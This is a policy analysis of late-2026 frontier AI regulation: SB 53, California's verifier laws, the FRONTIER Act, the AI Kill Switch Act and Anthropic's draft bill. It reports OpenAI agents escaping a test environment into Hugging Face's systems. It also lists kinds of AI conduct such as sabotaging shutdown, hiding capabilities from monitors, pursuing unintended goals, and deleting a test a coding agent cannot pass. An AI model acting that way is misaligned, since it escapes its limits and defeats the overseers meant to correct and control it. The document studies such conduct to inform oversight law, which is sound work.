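The $500 million revenue test is an entity threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for such thresholds because much of the danger comes from how a company behaves across all its work, including how it guards its secrets and uses models internally, rather than from one model's properties. An entity threshold also stays useful when training methods change. For example, it would have covered OpenAI for both GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A company can check its revenue before it trains anything, and small firms know they are exempt.

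An obvious objection is that a small developer can build a dangerous model. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from a Chinese company, was among the strongest open models when it came out in December 2024. It had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations by the usual formula, or about a thirtieth of California's threshold. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that further legislation may then be necessary.

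SB 53 widens this gap by imposing its full set of duties only on developers above both the compute threshold and the revenue threshold. Revenue is a good measure of whether a developer can afford to comply, but it doesn't reliably show whether the developer can build something dangerous. A laboratory with billions from investors and no product could train the world's most capable model and still be exempt from writing a framework. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test, which uses spending on AI research, would cover that laboratory.

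The opposite objection is that a pure spending test would cover large companies with harmless models. It would cover a carmaker that spends $1 billion a year on self-driving software, for example, although the carmaker's models could not help anyone make a weapon. The compute test in SB 53 excludes most such companies. The rest have to write some documents, which a company with $500 million in revenue can afford.

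Revenue and compute together are therefore a reasonable way to decide who must report, but California also needs a way to cover a small developer with an unusually capable model. The European Commission can designate such a model, whereas in California only the legislature can change the definitions. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to them every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

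### The first year of SB 53

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a long study of how to implement SB 53. The study argues that regulating too early may entrench bad rules, while waiting may leave the public exposed. It defends the law as a way out of this dilemma because it produces evidence for later decisions. The law's supporters now work on several sides of the issue. One of the study's writers has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the Office of Emergency Services, and Dean Ball, who advised them, has joined OpenAI.

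They treat basic choices as still open, including which companies the law should cover and how detailed a framework should be. The level of detail matters because companies' thresholds can differ widely, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's do for automated AI research, and SB 53 allows both. New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, while California asks only how they "approach" it, so New York may be better able to reject a vague framework.

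SB 53 gives California few means of verifying what companies claim, though Singer, Ziosi and colleagues credit the approach with empowering governments to do so. The Office of Emergency Services sees public documents that developers may redact, summaries of internal risk assessments, and incident reports. Developers must keep the unredacted versions for five years, but the law gives the office no express right to demand them or to test a model. The public sees even less, because incident reports are exempt from disclosure. The office's first annual summary, due on 1 January 2027, will be anonymised.

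The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 exposed a gap in the reporting duty. There is no report that it caused a death, an injury or damage anywhere near $1 billion. OpenAI could therefore argue that SB 53 did not require it to report the attack, unless its agents had deceived the company in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk. In September Newsom ordered experts to consider widening the definition to include such cases, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026).

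The Carnegie study calls SB 53 a "critical first step" and recommends that California strengthen independent evaluation, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The experts Newsom had convened went further in recommendations he released on 18 November. They want the state, rather than the companies, to set baseline standards for all developers, with independent testing during training as well as before release. Under their proposals, the state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors, as Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports.

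Under those rules, California could act against the lax developer as well as the strict one. But they are only recommendations, and the legislature would have to pass them. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will decide whether to sign or veto them.

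## Private verifiers licensed by government

Most governments, including California's, have few people who could test a frontier model and limited rights to look inside the companies that build them. Several recent laws and bills use private testers to address this problem. In the most ambitious version, a government decides what result it wants, and private bodies it licenses work out how to test for it.

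### Regulatory markets

The best-known account of the idea is *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies that such a scheme would regulate. They think existing approaches fail because legislators either write technical rules themselves and cannot keep up with the technology, or leave the rules to industry bodies and so let private companies decide how much risk the public must accept.

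Under Hadfield and Clark's alternative, a government sets a required outcome, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions or a reasonably low rate of accidents in self-driving cars. It licenses several private regulators and requires companies to buy the services of one. The private regulator writes the detailed requirements, monitors the company and penalises violations, and the government audits the private regulator. Hadfield and Clark hope competition will produce better testing technology, which they doubt the public sector would build. A private regulator could also hold licences in many countries, so governments could rely on the same tests without first agreeing on a single set of rules.

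The obvious danger is that companies will shop for the most lenient regulator. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), an early version of the proposal, addresses this by requiring each private regulator to show that it achieves the outcome set by the government to get and keep a licence. Regulators would then compete on things like price and convenience, not on how well they protect the public.

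In this design the government draws the most important threshold, the amount of harm it will accept, and the private regulator turns it into tests. The division works well for fraud, which happens often enough to count. It works much less well for catastrophes. Suppose a government will tolerate a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe per developer per year, and a lax private regulator lets the chance rise to 1 in 100. If this regulator oversees ten developers for five years, the probability that nothing goes wrong is

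(1 − 0.01)^50 ≈ 0.61

A strict regulator that kept the risk of disaster at 1 in 1,000 would have a 95% chance of a clean record, so the lax one would probably look just as good until it was too late to revoke its licence. The government would have to judge the lax regulator by its methods instead of its results, which requires some of the expertise that the scheme was meant to make unnecessary. Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets will not suit every circumstance, and rare disasters are a hard case for such markets.

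### California's voluntary version

On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which creates independent verification organisations (IVOs), and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors.

SB 813 began much closer to Hadfield and Clark's model. The versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that the Attorney General would originally have designated private bodies to certify AI models and withdraw certificates from unsafe ones. If someone sued a certified developer for injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. This presumption would have given developers a strong reason to seek a certificate.

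By January 2026, the bill had replaced the Attorney General with a state commission. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes IVOs, as the bill's source. Another version provided for audits against an "advanced safety standard", according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The final law has no certificates, presumption, commission or advanced standard.

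The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for choosing IVOs, including their expertise and how they handle conflicts of interest. The law expressly does not require any developer to hire one. An IVO may take payment at market rates from the developer it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. Each year, an IVO must tell the agency and the legislature about its methods and any relevant changes in its funding, but not what it found at any company. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit is relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

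*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the law as a "voluntary flexible framework". The law sets no outcome for IVOs to achieve, so it creates no new threshold. It gives California a way to identify competent verifiers, which would be useful if a later law made assessments compulsory.

AB 1405 is stricter about who may work as an auditor. From 1 January 2029, auditors must register before selling or carrying out an audit of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors may not check their own earlier work or have a financial interest that would impair their independence. They may not assign anyone who had a significant role in the audited matter at the company in the previous 12 months. The final law bars auditors from taking a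 job with the company only while the audit is under way, whereas an earlier version barred them for 12 months afterwards.

An auditor registers by paying a fee and filing some paperwork, and does not have to pass an examination. The auditor gives its report to the company, and the law does not require either one to send it to the state. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration, but it first gets a chance to correct the problem.

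### Compulsory verification in the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, would require the largest developers to undergo verification. These are developers that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model and that, over the previous 36 months, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending would need only a yearly audit of whether they follow their own frameworks, much as in Illinois.

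A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs. Each applicant would submit a plan that describes its tests, its staff and how it would check that a developer had fixed a problem. The Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate. An IVO would lose its licence if its methods became obsolete, or if models it had verified proved too dangerous. It would have a good reason to document problems, because it could keep its licence after such a failure by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer had not carried out.

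The IVO would assess whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", the benchmark for the whole scheme according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. On the natural reading, a model with benefits B and a probability p of causing harm H passes if

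B > p × H

Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 4% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $40 billion, so the model passes, although few people would knowingly accept those odds. The test also allows more danger from more useful models. The bill doesn't specify whose benefits count or how to value them, so two honest IVOs could disagree about whether the same model passes.

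Congress would therefore set a principle rather than a threshold. Developers would still define thresholds in their own frameworks, subject to minimum requirements from the Under Secretary, and the IVO would judge whether those thresholds were good enough. This would let an IVO fault a developer for lax thresholds, which California cannot do.

The IVO would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, including those for models the developer uses only internally. At least every six months, it would send a report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would respond, and the IVO another seven to give an opinion on whether that response was adequate. A developer that refused access could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The bill does not expressly require developers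 to carry out an IVO's recommendations, although the Under Secretary might require this by regulation. If an IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model.

Licensed IVOs would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Some protection is probably necessary, because a small nonprofit could hardly insure itself against a billion-dollar claim. But this immunity makes losing the licence the main penalty for careless work.

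The bill includes a check on whether IVOs might become too close to the industry. Every year the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, would report on how many IVOs there are, whether they can meet demand, how independent they are, and what Congress should change. The Comptroller General could identify a problem, but Congress or the Under Secretary would have to fix it.

### Evaluators inside the company

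Without waiting for a law, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with much the same access as its staff. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, which had already reviewed several of Anthropic's Risk Reports.

Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can require certain kinds of redactions. METR can publicly criticise those redactions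 without revealing the redacted content. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's permission to publish.

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which METR published on 5 November, was an early test of these rights. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers go faster. METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this assessment. That is hard to reconcile with the narrow redactions it had described three weeks earlier, unless the assessment had its own terms. Readers know that evidence is missing but cannot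 check whether it supports METR's conclusions. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could demand the unredacted version of an IVO's report.

Anthropic deserves some credit for giving up its veto, since NDTV reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. But Anthropic chose METR, and no law requires it to keep METR. Unless a contract between them prevents it, the company could end the arrangement, though it would have to explain why. METR also has no power to stop a model or change a threshold.

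### What happens when companies choose their auditors

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe a two-year trial in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested how much it matters who chooses and pays an auditor. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The state's regulator had to approve the auditors, but each factory chose and paid its own.

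The trial covered 473 factories. For 233 of them, chosen at random, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians repeated a sample of the measurements soon afterwards. In the second year, the auditors also earned more for accurate readings. The remaining 240 factories kept the old system.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter, but repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. The factories they audited also cut their pollution, especially those that had polluted most.

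The trial changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements alone. Bias is also harder to detect in AI verification than in audits of Gujarat's factories, which is a reason to worry more about incentives. A second measurement can expose an auditor who understates the dust from a chimney, but an IVO that gives a developer the benefit of the doubt on an ambiguous biology test has made a generous judgement rather than a false statement.

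Credit ratings are closer to AI assessments because they also involve forecasts. Before 2008, banks that issued mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities, and the US government had recognised the agencies. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. More competition would not necessarily have helped. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (2011) that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, its rivals' ratings of companies became more generous and worse at predicting defaults. This raises a concern about regulatory markets, which rely on competition between licensed private bodies.

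The Boeing 737 MAX shows the risk of having a company's own employees check its safety. The US aviation regulator had authorised some Boeing employees to certify parts of the plane on its behalf. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down. According to a 2020 report by the House transportation committee, several of the authorised employees knew that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a fault in that software, a delay Boeing considered potentially catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that they had told the regulator. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded reported possible undue pressure.

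METR's staff don't work for Anthropic, so they are more independent than Boeing's certifiers were. METR has also in the past refused payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. The AI proposals mostly do worse than the Gujarat trial:

| | Who chooses the verifier | Who pays | Who sees the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gujarat trial** | Researchers, at random | A central pool | The regulator |
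| **California's laws** | The developer | Usually the developer | The developer |
| **FRONTIER Act** | The developer, from a licensed list | Probably the developer | The developer and the government, then the public with redactions |
| **METR at Anthropic** | Anthropic | METR's donors, on its past policy | Anthropic, then the public with redactions |

The FRONTIER Act handles reporting well, but it keeps the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, in which companies choose and pay the firms that check them. Only a few companies would need an IVO, so an IVO with three clients of equal size would lose a third of its income if one left. Even an honest IVO would be aware of that risk. The Under Secretary could write strict conflict-of-interest rules, but they would be a weak remedy if clients can choose another verifier next time.

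### Could a government do the work itself?

Supporters of private verifiers reply that governments lack the staff to do this work, and both CAISSI and the EU's AI Office are small for the task. Developers and private evaluators can usually pay experts more, and a government might take years to build a comparable team. This is a strong argument for using private testers, at least for now.

But it is not a reason to let developers choose and pay them. The Gujarat trial used private auditors too. The Under Secretary could assign a licensed IVO to each of the largest developers for a fixed term and pay the IVOs from a common fund, financed by fees from those developers. A second IVO could then repeat a random sample of the tests. The FRONTIER Act already provides for part of this, because it would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings.

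Assigning verifiers to developers also has drawbacks. Very few organisations can assess a frontier model, and a verifier that already knows a developer's systems may find problems that a newcomer would miss. Terms of several years would reduce this second problem. Developers would also object to showing their secrets to a verifier they did not choose, although a licence can require confidentiality.

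Even a register that tests nothing costs money to run. The state agency that would run California's register estimated that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). The upper figure equals CAISSI's whole budget. A federal licensing office would also need enough experts to tell a good testing plan from a bad one, since the record of disasters would come too late to help.

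## Federal bills that would let government stop a model

If a verifier finds an imminent danger, someone needs the power to act on it, but Congress has never passed a law for stopping a dangerous AI model. When the Commerce Department moved against two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, it had to use export controls, which are meant to keep sensitive technology from going abroad. Access to the models stopped on 12 June and returned on 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) described the result as a "de facto licensing regime" and said a federal statute was urgently needed.

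Three proposals would create an explicit power to stop a model. Two are House bills introduced on 23 July 2026, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. The third is a draft that Anthropic has shown to members of Congress.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines catastrophic risk much as California does, and counts it as imminent if it is "present or impending". This emergency power would cover any developer that has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever its revenue, although only very large developers would have to hire an IVO.

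The Secretary would begin by issuing a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and lasts at most 45 days. The Secretary must normally give the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem before issuing the order, but can skip this step if the danger is too imminent to wait. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, at which the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. The Secretary must then decide within 30 days of the request. To stop the model for longer, the Secretary must make a written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days. Each renewal requires a new finding.

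A developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which may overturn it if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. That standard favours the government. No court may review a provisional order until a final one is issued, except to decide whether the law itself is constitutional. The Secretary could therefore stop a model for 45 days and let the order lapse without having to defend it before a judge. A second provisional order would need materially different facts.

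An order would also apply to fine-tuned versions of the model and to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, so a developer could not escape it by distilling the model into a new one. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. If the weights were already public, other people could keep running their copies.

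The bill would let the Under Secretary for AI Security raise the compute threshold but not lower it. It also requires the Under Secretary to take better algorithms into account when setting the threshold, which makes little sense because better algorithms are a reason to lower it.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a House bill by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would give the Secretary of Homeland Security the power to stop a model. The Secretary would act through the department's cybersecurity agency, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

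The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at current American cloud prices. It applies only to companies that offer such systems to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. On Heim and Koessler's optimistic estimate from 2024, $100 million would pay for about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. If computing prices halved, it would pay for 2.8 × 10^26. The threshold, measured in operations, therefore rises as computing gets cheaper, which spares smaller developers but could exempt models just as dangerous as those it used to cover.

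Homeland Security would have to update these definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards, and could consider a system's capabilities when doing so. Congress would thus set the initial threshold, and the department could raise or lower it.

Companies would have to be able to stop their systems, cut off users and suspend particular accounts. They would also have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after becoming aware of it. Such an incident occurs when a system does one of the following:

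- sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario
- behaves in an unintended way that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in economic damage

Only the last of these requires any harm. Read literally, the definition of loss of control could cover a coding agent that deletes a test it cannot pass, so companies might have to report incidents constantly. The government could respond to any of these incidents with an order, and the main limit is that the order must be proportionate to the incident.

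In another way, the Kill Switch Act is narrower than the FRONTIER Act, because Homeland Security could act only after an incident. If tests showed that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the department would have no power to stop the model until an incident occurred. The Secretary of Commerce could at least argue under the FRONTIER Act that the danger was impending.

A company that objects to an order has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and must obey in the meantime. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

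### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's draft bill would give the final decision to a judge. The government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls.

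Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to stop a model, and every other agency would lose any power to suspend one, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The draft is still private, so these details come from people who have seen it or from press reports.

Anthropic based the draft on its Advanced AI Framework, a set of proposals it published in June. Quartz (2026) lists four dangers in the framework, including AI that speeds up the development of AI. That danger is missing from the reported grounds for stopping a model, even though it is the one Anthropic now uses under its policy to decide when to delay. Faster research does not kill anyone directly, which may explain the omission. But a government that waits until the resulting models pose an imminent risk may have very little time to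 act.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coverage** | Over 10^26 operations | Over $100 million of computing and at least $500 million in revenue | In the June framework: a very large model, plus over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending a year |
| **Trigger** | Imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A past incident, such as loss of control, at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
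| **Who issues the order** | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security | Federal judge, at Commerce's request |
| **Length of the order** | Up to 45 days, then 90 days at a time | No limit in the bill | Not reported |
| **Review** | Hearing on a provisional order, court after a final one | Reconsideration by the Secretary, then an appeals court | A judge decides at the start |
| **Maximum penalty for defiance** | $10 million per violation per day, and 10 years in prison | $20 million a day | Not reported; the June framework proposed fines tied to global revenue |

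A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day. Defying an order would cost it up to 18% of a day's revenue for a single violation under the FRONTIER Act, and a little over a third under the Kill Switch Act. A company that believed it was about to win the AI race might pay the penalty. The FRONTIER Act would allow prison sentences, which are harder to treat as a business expense, but only for people who wilfully violate an order or direct others to. If the government proved a violation, the bill would also require a court to order compliance.

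### Would the bills have covered the Hugging Face breach?

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws, its agents broke out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. At least one of the models involved was unreleased, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The sponsors of both House bills cited the breach when they introduced the bills, two days after OpenAI disclosed it.

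The FRONTIER Act would clearly have covered an unreleased model, because it applies to development and internal use. It is less clear whether the danger was great enough to meet the bill's threshold. As far as is known, the breach killed nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage. But the bill's test is what a model might do next. The Secretary could have argued that a model able to break into one company without human direction might soon cause a far more expensive cyberattack. OpenAI could have replied that it had contained the agents, so no harm was impending. If that was true, the Secretary would have had to lift any order already in force.

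OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the breach under the FRONTIER Act. The bill treats loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident even if it causes no harm, and developers must report such an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has happened. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay by a non-lawyer, interprets the bill the same way. California's law has no reporting trigger this simple.

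The Kill Switch Act fits the breach less well, although the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents it as a response. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill concerns systems offered to third parties. But OpenAI meets that condition through its other models, and the shutdown duties then apply to any "covered technology of such covered entity". A court might read this to include a model that OpenAI uses only internally.

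The bigger obstacle is that a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. OpenAI described the breach as part of an internal evaluation, so it could claim this exclusion. The government could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and that the environment was no longer controlled once the agents left it. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could still reasonably argue that the whole episode was exempt.

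There is a good reason to exempt testing: testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose, and companies would have a reason to test less if it counted as an incident every time they succeeded. Congress could still cover the breach by limiting the exemption to behaviour that stays inside the test environment.

Anthropic's draft might also cover an unreleased model, since it applies to a model's "release or use" and the agents were using one. The breach involved a cyberattack and a failure of the developer's controls, which are two of the draft's three grounds. But the Commerce Department would still have had to convince a judge that a disaster with more than 50 victims or $1 billion in damage was imminent, which would have been difficult given what is publicly known about the breach.

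### Should a minister or a judge decide?

The case for an agency is partly about speed. Under either House bill, an official could stop a model with a single order, whereas Anthropic's draft requires the government to go to court first. Going to court may take less time than it seems, because federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours, sometimes before they hear the other side, and Congress could allow the same here. If agents are already attacking someone's systems, even an hour may be too long. The most useful part of the Kill Switch Act is therefore the developer's own ability to shut the agents down, which matters more in that situation than who signs the order.

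Agencies also have more expertise than judges. A judge would have to rely on experts for both sides, and the developer can usually afford more of them. Among agencies, the Commerce Department is a better choice than Homeland Security for most dangers because it includes the government's AI testing centre. Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency knows a lot about hacking but has no comparable role in testing models for biological risks.

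The FRONTIER Act gives the decision to the Secretary of Commerce, a political appointee, rather than to experts. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but can overrule them. If the government has published relevant testing methods, the Secretary must apply them before making a final finding, but can issue a provisional order without applying them.

The government's recent treatment of Anthropic shows why an AI company would want a judge to check the administration's decisions. In early 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its AI for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Raul (2026), in *Trump's Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond with a Law*, calls this retaliation unconstitutional, though he is not neutral, having signed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

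Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would reduce this risk by closing off other ways to restrict a model. The FRONTIER Act would bar all federal officials, including the president, from restricting a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk except through the bill's procedure. The Commerce Department could not use export controls for that purpose again. It could still use them if it gave a different reason, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was not about catastrophic risk.

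An official might also refuse to stop a dangerous model because its developer is a friend of the president. None of the three proposals deals with this. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could ignore an IVO's warning. Congress would hear about every order within three days, but the Secretary would not have to explain a decision not to issue one. The judge in Anthropic's proposal could not intervene either, because only the Commerce Department could bring the case.

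Even an honest official and an honest judge could disagree, because none of the proposals specifies how likely the disaster must be. Suppose stopping a model costs its developer and users an amount C each day, and a disaster would cost H. Stopping it for a day is worthwhile if the chance p that this prevents the disaster satisfies

p > C / H

If C is $100 million and H is $1 billion, p must be above 10%. If H is $100 billion, p only needs to be above 0.1%. Two people who agree about every test result could therefore reach opposite conclusions because they have different disasters in mind.

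Congress should probably let the Secretary of Commerce stop a model immediately, but require a judge's approval within a week or two. A wrongful order would then do limited damage, and the government would not have to win a court case while an attack was under way. The FRONTIER Act comes close to this, but it keeps a developer out of court for 45 days, which is too long. Congress should also require the Secretary to give it written reasons for rejecting an IVO's warning.

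### What Anthropic and OpenAI want

In its draft, Anthropic supports a government power to stop models but resists giving that power to an agency. According to Punchbowl's sources, cited in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)*, the company objected in July to giving the Commerce Department ongoing power to halt models and pushed for mandatory public disclosure of risks. The disagreement held up a Senate bill that was nearly ready.

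Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said on X that Anthropic's draft was "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. That seems right. The draft would require testing, outside evaluation and incident reports, which goes well beyond the White House accord. But it would let the government stop a model only in extreme cases, and Anthropic, which the law would regulate, defined those cases.

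OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September 2026, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. A rule that applied to all developers would address its complaint about having to pause alone. National rules would also suit a large developer that wants to avoid complying with a different law in every state. Support for national rules leaves open how strict they should be, and both companies would benefit from a mild federal law that displaced stricter state ones.

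### A federal ceiling or a federal floor

Congress sets the only threshold if federal law pre-empts, or displaces, stricter state laws. If states may be stricter, a developer that wants to sell the same model everywhere has to satisfy the strictest large state, which in practice may give California more influence over the threshold than Congress.

Congress has tried to stop states from regulating AI before. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and a later attempt through the annual defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Amodei had opposed the ban, warning that without a federal plan it would leave the country with neither state action nor a national policy, according to Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push*.

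In June 2026 Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models. Two technology trade associations supported it, while trade unions and consumer groups criticised its pre-emption clause. The Democratic leaders of a House commission on AI, including Lieu, said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*).

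Obernolte and Trahan then turned part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act, which limits pre-emption to three subjects but has no end date. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports. The sponsors' summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Those states might still argue that obligations already in force are not "new".

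Supporters of a federal ceiling argue that a catastrophe would cross state borders, and that 50 sets of audits and reports would cost a lot without making anyone much safer. Obernolte and his co-sponsors want to avoid such a "patchwork". Their concern about paperwork is fair, and it would be a good reason for a single national rule if that rule were strong and Congress could update it quickly.

The FRONTIER Act's ceiling has a serious flaw, however. It also shields developers below 10^26 operations from state rules on the three subjects, even though the bill imposes no duties on them. If a small company trained a dangerous model with little compute, no state law aimed at AI developers could require it to publish a safety framework or report an accident. The Under Secretary could not lower the federal threshold to cover the company, so only Congress could fill the gap.

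The ceiling may be less complete for stopping a model, since emergency shutdown is not one of the three subjects. California might still be able to adopt the shutdown power that Newsom's experts recommended in November, though a developer would surely argue that it conflicts with the federal procedure.

Anthropic's framework takes a position between a ceiling and no pre-emption. It opposes pre-emption unless Congress passes a law at least as strong as the framework, and wants any pre-emption to be "surgical", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Anthropic's draft would override some state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports. This meets Anthropic's own condition only if the draft is as strong as the framework, and it seems weaker in at least one respect because it omits AI-accelerated research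 as a ground for stopping a model.

Trahan has now moved towards a federal floor. On 19 November she released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that would keep state laws that protect people better than the federal law and override weaker ones. For example, the federal 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents would replace California's 15-day deadline, but a state could require a report within 24 hours. Someone would have to decide which law is stronger when a state has a shorter deadline but a narrower definition of an incident.

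*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites Politico as reporting that the revision would also require companies to disclose and audit their use of AI to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December. Trahan had not published bill text by 26 November and does not appear to have done so since, so the version in which the FRONTIER Act is a ceiling remains the only one formally before Congress.

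### Congress after the November elections

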